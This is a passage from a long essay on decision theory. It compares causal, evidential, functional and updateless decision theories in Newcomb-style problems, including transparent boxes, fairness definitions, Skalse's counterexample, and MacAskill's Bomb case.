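An agent that expects to two-box should put q near 0.01, and two-boxing then looks worse than one-boxing if s is above about $1,020. The agent therefore switches to one-boxing. Now q should be near 0.99, so two-boxing looks better and the agent switches back. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss another case of this instability, Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper made popular. Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow and will meet him there. If the man follows CDT and expects to stay in Damascus, he prefers to flee to Aleppo, and if he expects to flee, he prefers to stay. Newcomb's problem becomes unstable in the same way if the agent values defying the prediction at little more than the contents of Box A.

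### Reputation and later rounds

Suppose you are looking at a full Box B, and there is a chance x that you will play again. The next predictor will look up what you did this time and fill Box B if you took one box. One-boxing now costs you $1,000 and makes the next game worth $1,000,000 more, so CDT recommends it if x is above 0.001. The same calculation applies if other people hear what you did and reward you for it.

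The CDT agent still takes both boxes in any round it knows to be the last. It also takes both if the next predictor relies on a brain scan from before the first game, because its choice can't affect the scan.

A commenter on Schwarz's post about binding wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on treating utility as money or years in prison. Real people also care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfair offers. A payoff table that omits these concerns, or the promise in Parfit's hitchhiker, can make CDT look worse than it is.

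### Betting on what the box reveals

The stock-market strategy described earlier, one-boxing if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day, makes Box B a forecast of the index. You give up money for this forecast, because on days when the index falls you will usually find Box B empty.

Suppose that rises and falls are equally likely, that the predictor errs 1 percent of the time under the full-box rule, and that your own trades don't move the index. You average $990,000 from the boxes if the index rises and $11,000 if it falls, or $500,500 overall. Always one-boxing averages $990,000, so the forecast costs you $489,500.

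In return, you can bet W on a rise when Box B is full and on a fall when it is empty. At even odds you win 99 percent of the time, for an average profit of 0.98W. The strategy therefore pays if you can bet more than about $499,500. Options can provide these odds, because a fairly priced option that pays off half the time must pay, on average, twice its price when it does.

You can get a forecast much more cheaply by choosing a rarer event. Resolve to one-box unless the index crashes, where the chance of a crash is r. Now you lose the million only on rare days, at an average cost of 979,000r. If you find Box B empty, you bet W on a crash at fair odds, which return W/r if you win. Your average profit is

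0.99W − W × [0.99r + 0.01(1 − r)] = 0.98W(1 − r).

| Chance of a crash | Average cost of the forecast | Stake needed to come out ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $97,900 | $110,998 |
| 0.01 | $9,790 | $10,091 |
| 0.001 | $979 | $1,000 |

With a 1 percent chance of a crash, only half of the empty boxes are the predictor's mistakes, but this hardly matters to someone betting on a mistake at odds of 99 to 1. Someone who could stake $10 million would make about $9.7 million on average, nearly ten times what Box B can hold.

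A CDT or EDT agent can't use this strategy unless it binds itself. By the end of the day, the bets have been settled and Box B still holds whatever it held that morning, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the index did. The predictor foresees this, so an empty Box B carries no information about the market. Allowing bets can therefore add millions to a UDT agent's average payoff and nothing to a CDT agent's. Since the winnings depend on the policy, they fail the test for removable terms, and a modeller who wants to exclude them has to change the story. For example, the agent could be required to choose at once, have no access to a market, or face a predictor that knows nothing about share prices.

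### Neal's conditions for a valid problem

Neal lists thirteen conditions that a genuine Newcomb problem must meet, several of which concern the procedure. The participants must be human, and some must take one box and others both. The predictor must be part of the physical world and fill the boxes before the participants deliberate. The participants then have plenty of time to decide and are free to change their minds. The predictor must be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the participants must have good evidence of its accuracy.

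Two further conditions exclude outside payoffs. A participant's utility must depend only on the money they obtain, and only the money from a single episode may count. Participants must not want to influence later predictions, what another participant receives, or the predictor's wealth. Neal thinks this probably means that nobody may take part twice.

An experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992) shows how easily the money condition can fail. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. Box A held 20 points, and Box B might hold 250. Supposedly, 92 percent of people who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. By these figures, one-boxing was worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5, and 65 percent of participants one-boxed. But the program didn't exist, and Neal points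 out that only about a dollar was at stake. For that little money, people may have chosen for other reasons, such as curiosity or not wanting to seem greedy.

Neal also requires, in condition (k), that nothing you know changes the probability that the predictor is right, given your act. A transparent box violates this condition because once you see the million, the predictor is certainly right if you one-box and certainly wrong if you two-box, whatever its general record. So the transparent problem isn't a valid Newcomb problem by this standard, and Neal's verdicts are about opaque boxes.

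### Neal's two verdicts

Neal argues that you should take both boxes in any version that someone could stage today. The predictor in such a version would sort people into categories using ordinary facts about them, and find out how often people in each category one-box. In one of his examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent one-box, and the other 20 percent to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor fills Box B for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It is then right about 77 percent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

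The average winnings in this example show what is at issue:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers within each group, but one-boxers do better overall because more of them belong to the group for which the predictor always fills the box. If you don't know your group, EDT treats one-boxing as evidence that you are in that favoured group. Neal compares one-boxing for this reason to giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since the choice and the prize share a cause and neither affects the other.

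Neal illustrates this with an impersonal version that has a single category. The predictor fills Box B for everyone if most people one-box, and for no one otherwise. You know that 80 percent of people choose the same way, but not which way. If you regard yourself as typical, then under EDT the expected value of one-boxing is $800,000 and that of two-boxing is $201,000. Yet the million goes to everyone or to no one, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. This is a good argument against one-boxing when the predictor looks only at your category, but it doesn't settle what to do if the predictor follows your actual reasoning.

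For that case Neal recommends taking only Box B. He argues that a human predictor's accuracy could reach something like 99.99 percent only through a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, so you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as it did for Demski's agent that might be the predictor's model. If each possibility is equally likely, one-boxing is better by

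½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500.

EDT also recommends one-boxing here, so Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor is no argument for EDT over CDT.

The sum requires the simulation to care about money that only the real participant will receive. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for it not to, since its thoughts are nearly identical to the participant's and it can't be sure that it isn't the participant. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that participants have no interest in what anyone else receives, because the simulation has to count as the same person when it cares about the money but as a separate chooser when it works out what its choice causes. However, CDT still one-boxes as long as the simulation values the participant's dollars at more than a thousandth of its own.

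Neal also concedes that someone unsure whether they are real may not know the set-up well enough for the problem to be valid. If so, he would say no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible.

### Fair and decision-determined problems

Outside payoffs depend on what an agent does. The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a problem called Discrimination, in which the prize depends on the agent's decision theory instead. The predictor leaves Box B empty if it detects that the agent runs TDT, and otherwise puts in $1 million. A TDT agent can't get more than $1,000 whatever it chooses, so its poor result is not evidence that it chose badly.

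Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem meets this standard. An older term from discussions of TDT, "decision-determined", describes a problem whose reward depends on the decision an agent makes or would make, not on how it reaches that decision.

If Box B is opaque and the predictor perfect, you can read both conditions as being about the act performed, since everyone who one-boxes gets the same amount. This reading fails when Box B is transparent. Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, the conformist and the rebel both take only Box B, but the conformist gets $1,000,000 and the rebel gets nothing. Their winnings differ because of how each would respond to a full box. Drescher's problem therefore counts as fair only if "behaviour" includes responses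 to observations that the agent may never make.

When a fair problem's payoffs may depend on your policy, the definition of fairness must specify which observations a policy covers. If a policy included your response to every problem you might ever read about, a prize for what you would do in an unrelated problem would depend only on your policy, and almost any problem short of Discrimination would be fair. The words "in the problem at hand" are meant to prevent this, but they also need to be defined.

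### An attempt at a formal definition

One forum writer who had found no formal definition of fairness in the literature proposed one in several steps:

- A **fair environment** is a function, possibly a random one, that takes the acts of all the players and returns their payoffs, F(x₁, …, x_N) = [X₁, …, X_N]. It has no other information about the players.
- An **agent** takes a fair environment and a list of the agents in it, including itself, and returns a probability for each of its acts.
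- A **fair agent** is one whose choice depends only on a finite number of its own probabilities about how agents will fare in fair environments. Any agents it considers from outside the original problem must be fair too.
- A **fair problem** is a fair environment with one player marked as the chooser, in which all the other players are fair agents.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the second player, and it can either fill Box B or leave it empty. Your choice and the predictor's together determine the payoff. The predictor bases its choice on how likely it thinks you are to one-box, so it is a fair agent and the problem is fair. The problem is still fair if the predictor has a 1 percent error rate. It becomes unfair if the predictor rewards people who consciously endorse one-boxing, even if they misunderstand the instructions and take both boxes.

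The definition doesn't cover transparent boxes because it has no place for an observation between the predictor's act and yours. One repair is to treat the four policies as your acts. The environment then maps a policy and the state of the box, full or empty, to an amount of money, and the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on the probability that your policy one-boxes on seeing it full. This makes the full-box problem fair, but it leaves you no choice to make once you have seen the million.

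The writer also wanted to allow some predictions about what you would do in other problems. PrudentBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates with you only if it can prove that you will cooperate with it and that you would defect against a program that always defects. The second check lets it exploit players who cooperate with everyone. This check depends on what you would do in another fair problem, so the writer counted PrudentBot as fair.

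Unfairness can get in the same way. BlueEyedBot is unfair because it cooperates only with blue-eyed agents. MetaBlueEyedBot doesn't check eye colour itself, but it tries to cooperate only with agents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot, so it indirectly rewards eye colour. The definition is meant to exclude MetaBlueEyedBot by requiring that any other problem a fair agent considers also be fair.

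The writer acknowledged several gaps in the definition. It doesn't specify what counts as a subjective probability, so a modeller could hide BlueEyedBot's prejudice in the way an agent forms its beliefs. It also defines fair agents in terms of other fair agents, which could lead to an infinite regress. Ranking agents by complexity, and letting each consider only simpler ones, would stop the regress but might exclude agents that should be included. The writer hoped, but hadn't shown, that random choices would give every fair environment a consistent outcome, and wasn't sure that the definition excludes every version of MetaBlueEyedBot.

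Another forum member questioned the whole project, arguing that an updateless agent should prepare for whatever it might observe, including unfair situations, in proportion to how much it cares about each case.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which the million goes to people who would two-box in the ordinary problem, is a good test of these definitions. Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a prize of this kind as an example of what fairness excludes, because it rewards behaviour in a different problem. But the formal definition counts Newcomb's Revenge as fair. The demon decides by its probability that you would two-box in Newcomb's problem, which is itself fair, and if PrudentBot is a fair agent, so is the demon. Under this definition, an FDT agent can therefore leave a fair problem with $1,000 while a CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000.

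Schwarz doesn't see why the Revenge should be less fair than the original. Each demon gives a million to people it believes to have a certain disposition, and the two cases look "completely analogous" to him.

A defender of FDT can point out that the prediction in Newcomb's problem is about the choice you are now making, whereas nothing you decide in the Revenge has any bearing on the million. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, so it can't show that a theory gives bad advice about that problem. A CDT agent will reply that nothing it decides in Newcomb's problem has any bearing on the million either. The difference persuades only someone who already accepts that a choice and an accurate prediction of it should vary together.

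This distinction is harder to maintain when the boxes are transparent. Under the full-box rule, a two-boxer who sees an empty Box B has lost a million because of what it would have done if it had seen a full one. It isn't in that situation, just as a player in the Revenge isn't in Newcomb's problem. But the two-boxer would have seen a full box if it had followed a different policy, whereas no policy would put a player in the Revenge into Newcomb's problem.

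A modeller can remove even this difference by joining the two problems, with a random draw deciding which one you face. The joint problem depends only on what you would do in it, so it is fair even by the informal standard. If the draw is weighted towards the Revenge, a UDT agent two-boxes in the ordinary problem too. Whether the Revenge is fair therefore depends partly on where the modeller starts the problem.

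### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In "agent simulates predictor", a problem that forum writers credit to Drescher, Box B is opaque again, but the chooser has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor uses general reasoning about how the chooser thinks. The chooser can run the predictor's entire calculation and learn what is in Box B, so the box is effectively transparent to it.

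Suppose the chooser learns the contents of the boxes by running a simulation, then takes both boxes because the contents are now a known fact. The predictor can work out that the chooser reasons this way, so it leaves Box B empty. A less powerful chooser that couldn't run the simulation would have one-boxed and received the million. Ignoring observations, as UDT does, isn't enough to prevent this loss, because the chooser learned the contents by calculation.

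The same thing can happen in bargaining. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows little about UDT except that the agent is an excellent predictor, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do against a 9. It ends up with $1 to the person's $9 because it is the better predictor.

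Both definitions above seem to count this version of Newcomb's problem as fair, since the predictor responds only to what it expects the chooser to do. The formal definition also leaves out limits on computing power, which cause the trouble here. In a forum discussion, one participant wanted to define fair problems in a way that excludes this case, because they suspected that any theory that handles it well must do badly elsewhere. Another answered that a theory could tell the chooser to identify the kind of problem first and then use the method that suits it. If so, some theory does well on both kinds of problem, and defining this case as unfair would only excuse the theories that fail on it.

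### The case for a limit and the case against this one

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows that switching methods can't make a theory succeed in every problem. Let XDT be any decision theory. You may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the other box gets $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the other box gets $1,000. Adding a special rule for this case produces a new theory, which fails in a new version of the problem.

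Whoever sets up the problem only has to work out what XDT recommends, without checking which theory the player follows, and the boxes hold the same amounts for every player. Defenders of CDT therefore can't use a reply they have in Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them more.

The problems in which TDT does badly follow the same pattern. In the first puzzle in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the predictor simulates a TDT agent and fills Box B for everyone if the simulation one-boxes. TDT agents one-box and get $1,000,000, while CDT agents take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

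Yudkowsky and Soares recognise the difficulty. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. They think the right comparison is between FDT's result in this game and CDT's result in a matching game that uses a copy of a CDT agent instead. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or even whether one always exists. They claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, if someone can make the notion of fairness precise.

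Critics object that this notion unduly favours FDT because it allows rewards for being predictable, which benefit FDT, but excludes rewards for behaviour in other problems, where FDT loses out. A defender of CDT could equally define a class of problems in which only causal effects count and declare CDT the winner.

Another critic uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. An agent that follows FDT or a similar theory may accept $1 from a rock with "$9 for me" written on it, since refusing won't change the rock. It refuses the same offer from a person who made it because they expected the agent to give in. Because the agent treats identical offers differently depending on how the proposer arrived at them, the game isn't fair to the proposer. The critic says that restricting the contest to fair problems is like holding a race for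 tortoises only and declaring the hare the best racer.

The usual reply is that everyone needs some limit on which problems count, because for any theory you can imagine a being that pays a fortune to whoever rejects it. This is true and justifies excluding Discrimination, but it doesn't justify drawing the line exactly where FDT needs it. Skalse's problem shows that any theory can be defeated even when the payoffs depend only on acts.

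Skalse considers whether the agents in that counterexample face the same problem, and distinguishes three senses of "same". Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same states, acts and consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probabilities to everything. An XDT agent and its rival see the same boxes, but if each knows its own theory, they have different beliefs about what they would get by choosing the opaque box. Requiring epistemic equivalence would therefore rule out the counterexample. It would also rule out comparisons between CDT and EDT agents in the ordinary Newcomb problem if they can predict their own choices, because each could then infer what the opaque box holds.

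With transparent boxes, even the weaker requirement of experiential equivalence is too strict. Under the full-box rule, a conformist usually sees a million dollars and a committed two-boxer usually sees an empty box, so comparing their winnings means comparing people who saw different things.

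## How to score decision theories against one another

Two people can agree on every payoff in a problem and still rank the same theories in opposite orders. One might average the winnings from each act, while the other averages the winnings from each way of deciding. They might also disagree about whether to count everyone who follows a theory or only the people who saw the same boxes.

### The argument from riches

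In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis tries to answer the one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" One-boxers end up with millions and two-boxers with thousands, and one-boxers think this shows that two-boxing is a mistake.

Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. Box B was already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the money for people who would choose irrationally. He used the word "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

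Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this reply. They would if a predictor could also enrich people for doing what EDT forbids. He therefore imagined a predictor that leaves the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. The story is contradictory either way, and Lewis regretfully concluded that the two sides had reached a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is right.

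Lewis's proof that a predictor can't pre-reward what EDT forbids doesn't carry over to a transparent Box B. The proof assumes that, whichever act the chooser considers, they are almost sure the predictor got it right. But someone who sees that Box B is full knows that the predictor was wrong if they two-box. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing there, although the full-box rule reserves the million for people who would one-box. So the predictor pre-rewards one-boxing, which EDT forbids. An EDT agent could have worked this out before looking.

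Greene uses the transparent problem to turn the argument from riches against EDT. EDT agents get rich when Box B is opaque but end up as poor as CDT agents when it is transparent. Followers of a theory that recommends one-boxing even when the million is visible can then ask both groups why they aren't rich. Greene concludes that one-boxers' winnings in the original problem don't vindicate EDT, because its success doesn't generalise.

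### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene suggests thinking of a decision problem as an experiment. A pharmacist who tests a drug varies the treatment, holds other causes fixed, and records what happens to the patients. A decision theorist can run a similar experiment in imagination, but has to choose what to vary.

If you vary the act and hold the contents of Box B fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more whether the box is opaque or transparent. If you vary the act and let the prediction vary with it, as EDT does, one-boxing earns more with an opaque box and two-boxing earns more with a transparent one. If you vary the theory the agent follows, the theory affects what the box contains, and agents whose theories recommend one-boxing earn more in both problems. Greene therefore thinks the dispute is about what to vary, and that someone who thinks entirely in causal terms can still favour one-boxing.

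Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that the agents who follow it do best on average. The test requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited reasoning power, and that their rewards not depend on which theory they follow as such. This last requirement is close to the conditions for fair problems. Without it, a theory could score badly just because its followers are punished for following it, much as a flu treatment could look ineffective just because someone poisons all the patients who take it.

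Greene also rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, and would do so whether or not one-boxing was irrational. Greene reads Lewis as making only the weaker claim that one-boxing is irrational and that the predictor happens to reward it. A two-boxer can consistently say this, but must then accept that rational agents end up poorer and cannot blame the predictor for it.

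Greene's test gives less support to one-boxing than FDT does. The experiment starts when the agent could first have adopted a theory, so it must hold fixed any prediction made before the agent was born. If the predictor filled the box after studying the agent's grandparents, the agent's theory had no effect on what went in. An experiment that let the prediction vary would instead test whatever produced the agent. For FDT, it doesn't matter when the predictor made the prediction, only how the prediction is linked to the agent's decision function.

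Three earlier theories come close to what Greene wants:

- David Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan if adopting it would have been best at some earlier time. He didn't specify the time, and the answer changes from one-boxing to two-boxing once the prediction has happened.
- Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans it has actually made. It gains nothing if it first hears about the predictor when it is already facing the boxes.
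- Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory follows the plan you would have chosen with the beliefs you held before you had any evidence. If those beliefs gave less than about a 0.001 chance to your being located before the prediction, the causal version of this theory two-boxes.

Greene finds none of the three fully satisfactory and suggests that FDT might solve Meacham's problem because it doesn't depend on when the prediction happened.

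### Comparing people who saw the same boxes

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells argues that the argument from riches confuses doing well because you had good opportunities with doing well because you chose well. He illustrates this with a problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you appear to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer but forgoes $1,000 every month, while Green couldn't have done any better.

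Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor looks for a brain property that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack, people with that property get the chance to win a million and the others don't. To judge who chose well, you have to compare people who had the same opportunities.

In the transparent problem, this means comparing agents who saw the same contents. Suppose 1,000 agents of each kind face the full-box rule with a predictor that errs 1 percent of the time.

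| | CDT or EDT agents | FDT or UDT agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See a full Box B | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each |
| See an empty Box B | 990 agents, $1,000 each | 10 agents, $1,000 each |
| Average over everyone | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Average if half of each group had seen a full box | $501,000 | $500,500 |

Averaged over all agents, those using FDT or UDT earn $979,010 more than those using CDT or EDT. Among agents who saw a full box, those using CDT or EDT earn $1,000 more, and among agents who saw an empty box, all earn the same. So CDT and EDT score higher in any comparison that gives both pairs of theories the same mix of full and empty boxes, as long as some boxes are full.

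The ranking also reverses under the empty-box rule, but this time because of the empty boxes. UDT agents, who are rebels under this rule, have by far the higher average payoff. However, they only tie with CDT agents when the box is full, and they get $1,000 less when it is empty.

Whether to compare only people who saw the same contents depends on whether you are testing a decision theory or an act. If a theory affects what the predictor puts in the box, matching people by contents removes most of that theory's effect. Similarly, a vaccine trial that looked only at people who caught the disease would miss most of the vaccine's benefit, which is preventing the disease. But the contents are already in place before anyone takes one box or two, so a test of that act should hold them fixed. Wells's objection therefore works against using the argument from riches to judge acts, but it doesn't show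 that a theory's effect on the prediction is a matter of luck.

### A fair coin and a dishonest-looking light

Wells also looked for a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents still do worse. In "Newcomb Coin Toss", a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gains you nothing. A predictor has already guessed whether you will pay for the box. The predictor turned a light on if the box holds the cheque and it expected you to take the box for free, and left the light off if the box holds the bill and it expected you to pay. Otherwise, it tossed another coin to set the light. Before deciding, you can look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

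With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent that looks at the light calculates the following:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | $3,000 | ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 = $2,667 |
| Light off | ⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 = −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

The EDT agent would therefore pay for the box whatever the light shows, and lose $2,000 on average. Because it can foresee this, it pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The same fair coin fills the box for both agents, so worse opportunities don't explain the EDT agent's losses.

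An EDT agent that could bind itself to look and then take the box for free would do as well as the CDT agent. Wells replies that the CDT agent doesn't bind itself either and still does better, so the inability to bind can't explain the difference. A UDT agent also gains $1,000 on average, since no policy affects what is in the box and paying $3,000 for it is a waste. So in this problem, scoring by policy and matching people by their opportunities both count against EDT.

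*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT against this argument. It denies that Wells has described a problem in which his main claim is true. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. It also offers a case in which both kinds of agent have the same opportunities but CDT agents end up poorer.

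Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the appeal to opportunities using Frankfurt cases, a type of example from the debate about free will. In these cases, someone stands ready to make you act in a certain way if you are about to do anything else, but never has to step in because you act that way on your own. Many philosophers say that you had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this can't also defend two-boxers by saying that they never had an opportunity to make more than $1,000.

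Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes another problem in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, this one involving a series of choices. Weatherson draws the more modest conclusion that higher average winnings in Newcomb's problem don't show much, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average and cases in which the other does.

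### Making a whole population follow a theory

Sjölander complains that writers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes a measure. The score of theory d is the average utility, E[U(d)], that would result if a policymaker made everyone in a population follow d, perhaps through education.

Let A(d) be 1 if people made to follow d take both boxes and 0 if they take one. Let Y(d) be 1 if the predictor then expects two-boxing and 0 if it expects one-boxing. With a small prize x and a large prize z, the score in the opaque problem is

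E[U(d)] = x × P(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − P(Y(d) = 1)).

This is the additive split again. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for people who follow EDT to one-box. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. CDT then scores higher if

Δ < x / z,

which is 0.001 for the usual prizes.

Δ is 1 if the theory determines the prediction and 0 if it has no effect on the prediction, for example when the predictor fills half the boxes whatever people do.

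| | Everyone follows EDT | Everyone follows CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory fixes the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Theory has no effect on the prediction | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT in any problem where people have the correct beliefs for their theory and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because a theory can affect the prediction as well as the act.

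Even in the no-effect case, the predictor can be accurate before the policymaker intervenes. Suppose it bases its predictions on age and education, which happen to correlate strongly with one-boxing. EDT agents learn that one-boxers usually find the million, so they one-box. Once everyone follows EDT, everyone one-boxes, but their ages and education haven't changed and half of them find an empty box. The policymaker's intervention has made the statistics behind their choice false, much as a population of CDT agents would in the smoking lesion problem.

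MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an even simpler example, in which Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only your nationality. Changing your decision theory doesn't change your nationality, so Δ = 0 and two-boxing scores higher. MacAskill argues that FDT would also two-box here, and counts this against FDT because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. One defender of FDT replied that with such a crude predictor it isn't clear that anyone should one-box, and Sjölander's measure supports this reply.

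Sjölander works out only the opaque problem, but the measure extends to a transparent Box B. Under the full-box rule, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they get the same score if the predictor treats them alike. The useful comparison is with the conformist's policy. If a fraction f of CDT agents and a fraction g of conformists find the box full, the scores are

- CDT or EDT: 1,000 + 1,000,000f;
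- conformist: 1,000,000g + 1,000(1 − g).

The conformist scores higher if g − f is more than 0.001g. If the policy fixes the prediction, then g = 1 and f = 0, so the conformist gets $1,000,000 and the other agent gets $1,000. If the policy has no effect on the prediction and half the boxes are full, the conformist gets $500,500 and the other agent gets $501,000. These last two figures match the earlier comparison, in which half of each group saw a full box. Matching agents by what they saw therefore gives the same result as assuming that their policies had no effect on the predictor.

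By this measure, UDT does at least as well as any other theory whenever its beliefs about the problem are right, because it chooses the policy with the highest average payoff, and that is how the measure ranks policies. Someone who doubts that policies are what matters will therefore learn little from UDT's high score.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main example shows how much you can lose by following the policy with the best average. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying it had predicted that you would take Right. You are the last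 person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor.

CDT and EDT tell you to take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take Left. If your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and you would save $100.

MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any plausible theory must follow, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you know which state of the world you are in and what each act will pay, you should choose the act that pays the most. Spencer and Wells treat a similar rule as the easy part of decision theory. Under their rule, an agent who knows the actual value of every option may choose one only if no other is worth more. Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids leaving $1,000 behind when the million is visible. A one-boxer who is comfortable breaking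 the rule in that case may still hesitate when the same reasoning leads to a painful death.

FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's description doesn't specify. Suppose it saw a bomb in Left. If dying this way is as bad as losing L dollars, a policy of taking Left in front of a bomb costs 10⁻²⁴ × L on average, because you meet the bomb only when the predictor is wrong. A policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy if L is less than $10²⁶. If someone thinks burning to death is worse than losing that much, even FDT recommends that they take Right.

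If the simulation instead saw an empty Left box, it would take that box for free, and the predictor would leave the real one empty. If you then find a bomb there, the predictor has made a mistake, and what you do in front of the bomb had no effect on the prediction. A commenter on the essay pointed out that UDT then recommends Right. The two versions of the Bomb case differ in the same way as the empty-box and full-box rules, so the case is an objection to UDT only in the version that resembles the empty-box rule. In that version, taking the bomb is like leaving the $1,000 next to an empty Box B, but with a far greater loss.

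### Replies to the Bomb case

In a comment that MacAskill quotes, Demski said that FDT is supposed to do well when judged by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees anything. By those probabilities, someone prepared to take Left will almost certainly save $100. A defender of this view compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and then says the bet was irrational.

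The comparison ignores that the person looking at the bomb can still take Right and live, whereas the gambler has already lost. A defender can answer that someone who would back out at this point never had the favourable bet, because the predictor would have expected it and put the bomb in Left. That is a good reason to want to be someone who wouldn't back out, but it doesn't help the person already looking at the bomb.

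MacAskill thinks earlier probabilities are the wrong standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. Choosing by your earlier expectations, he says, would give you the avocado. This objection fails because a policy can respond to what you learn. Even by your earlier probabilities, "eat whichever I turn out to prefer" beats "always eat avocado". Planning by your earlier probabilities and updating on the evidence lead you to the same sandwich, and they differ in the Bomb case only because the plan affects what you see.

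The same defender argued that nobody should state a decision problem without saying how agents come to face it. The Bomb case gives the predictor's error rate, so it implies a range of situations. The visible bomb is a tiny part of that range, and MacAskill asks only about that part. Without the error rate, though, FDT would have no reason to take Left, and the example would be a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee.

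One commenter thought a version of the Bomb case succeeds as an objection to UDT when the agent is human. If the simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about what happens to *them* can take Right, reasoning that Left will kill them if they are real and that the choice makes no difference to them if they are a simulation about to end. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in the history is you. Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would have wanted to bind themselves to Left before looking. The first agreed, but pointed out that the person hadn't done so.

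### Schwarz's criticism

Schwarz makes a similar objection with lower stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you shouldn't pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid blackmail.

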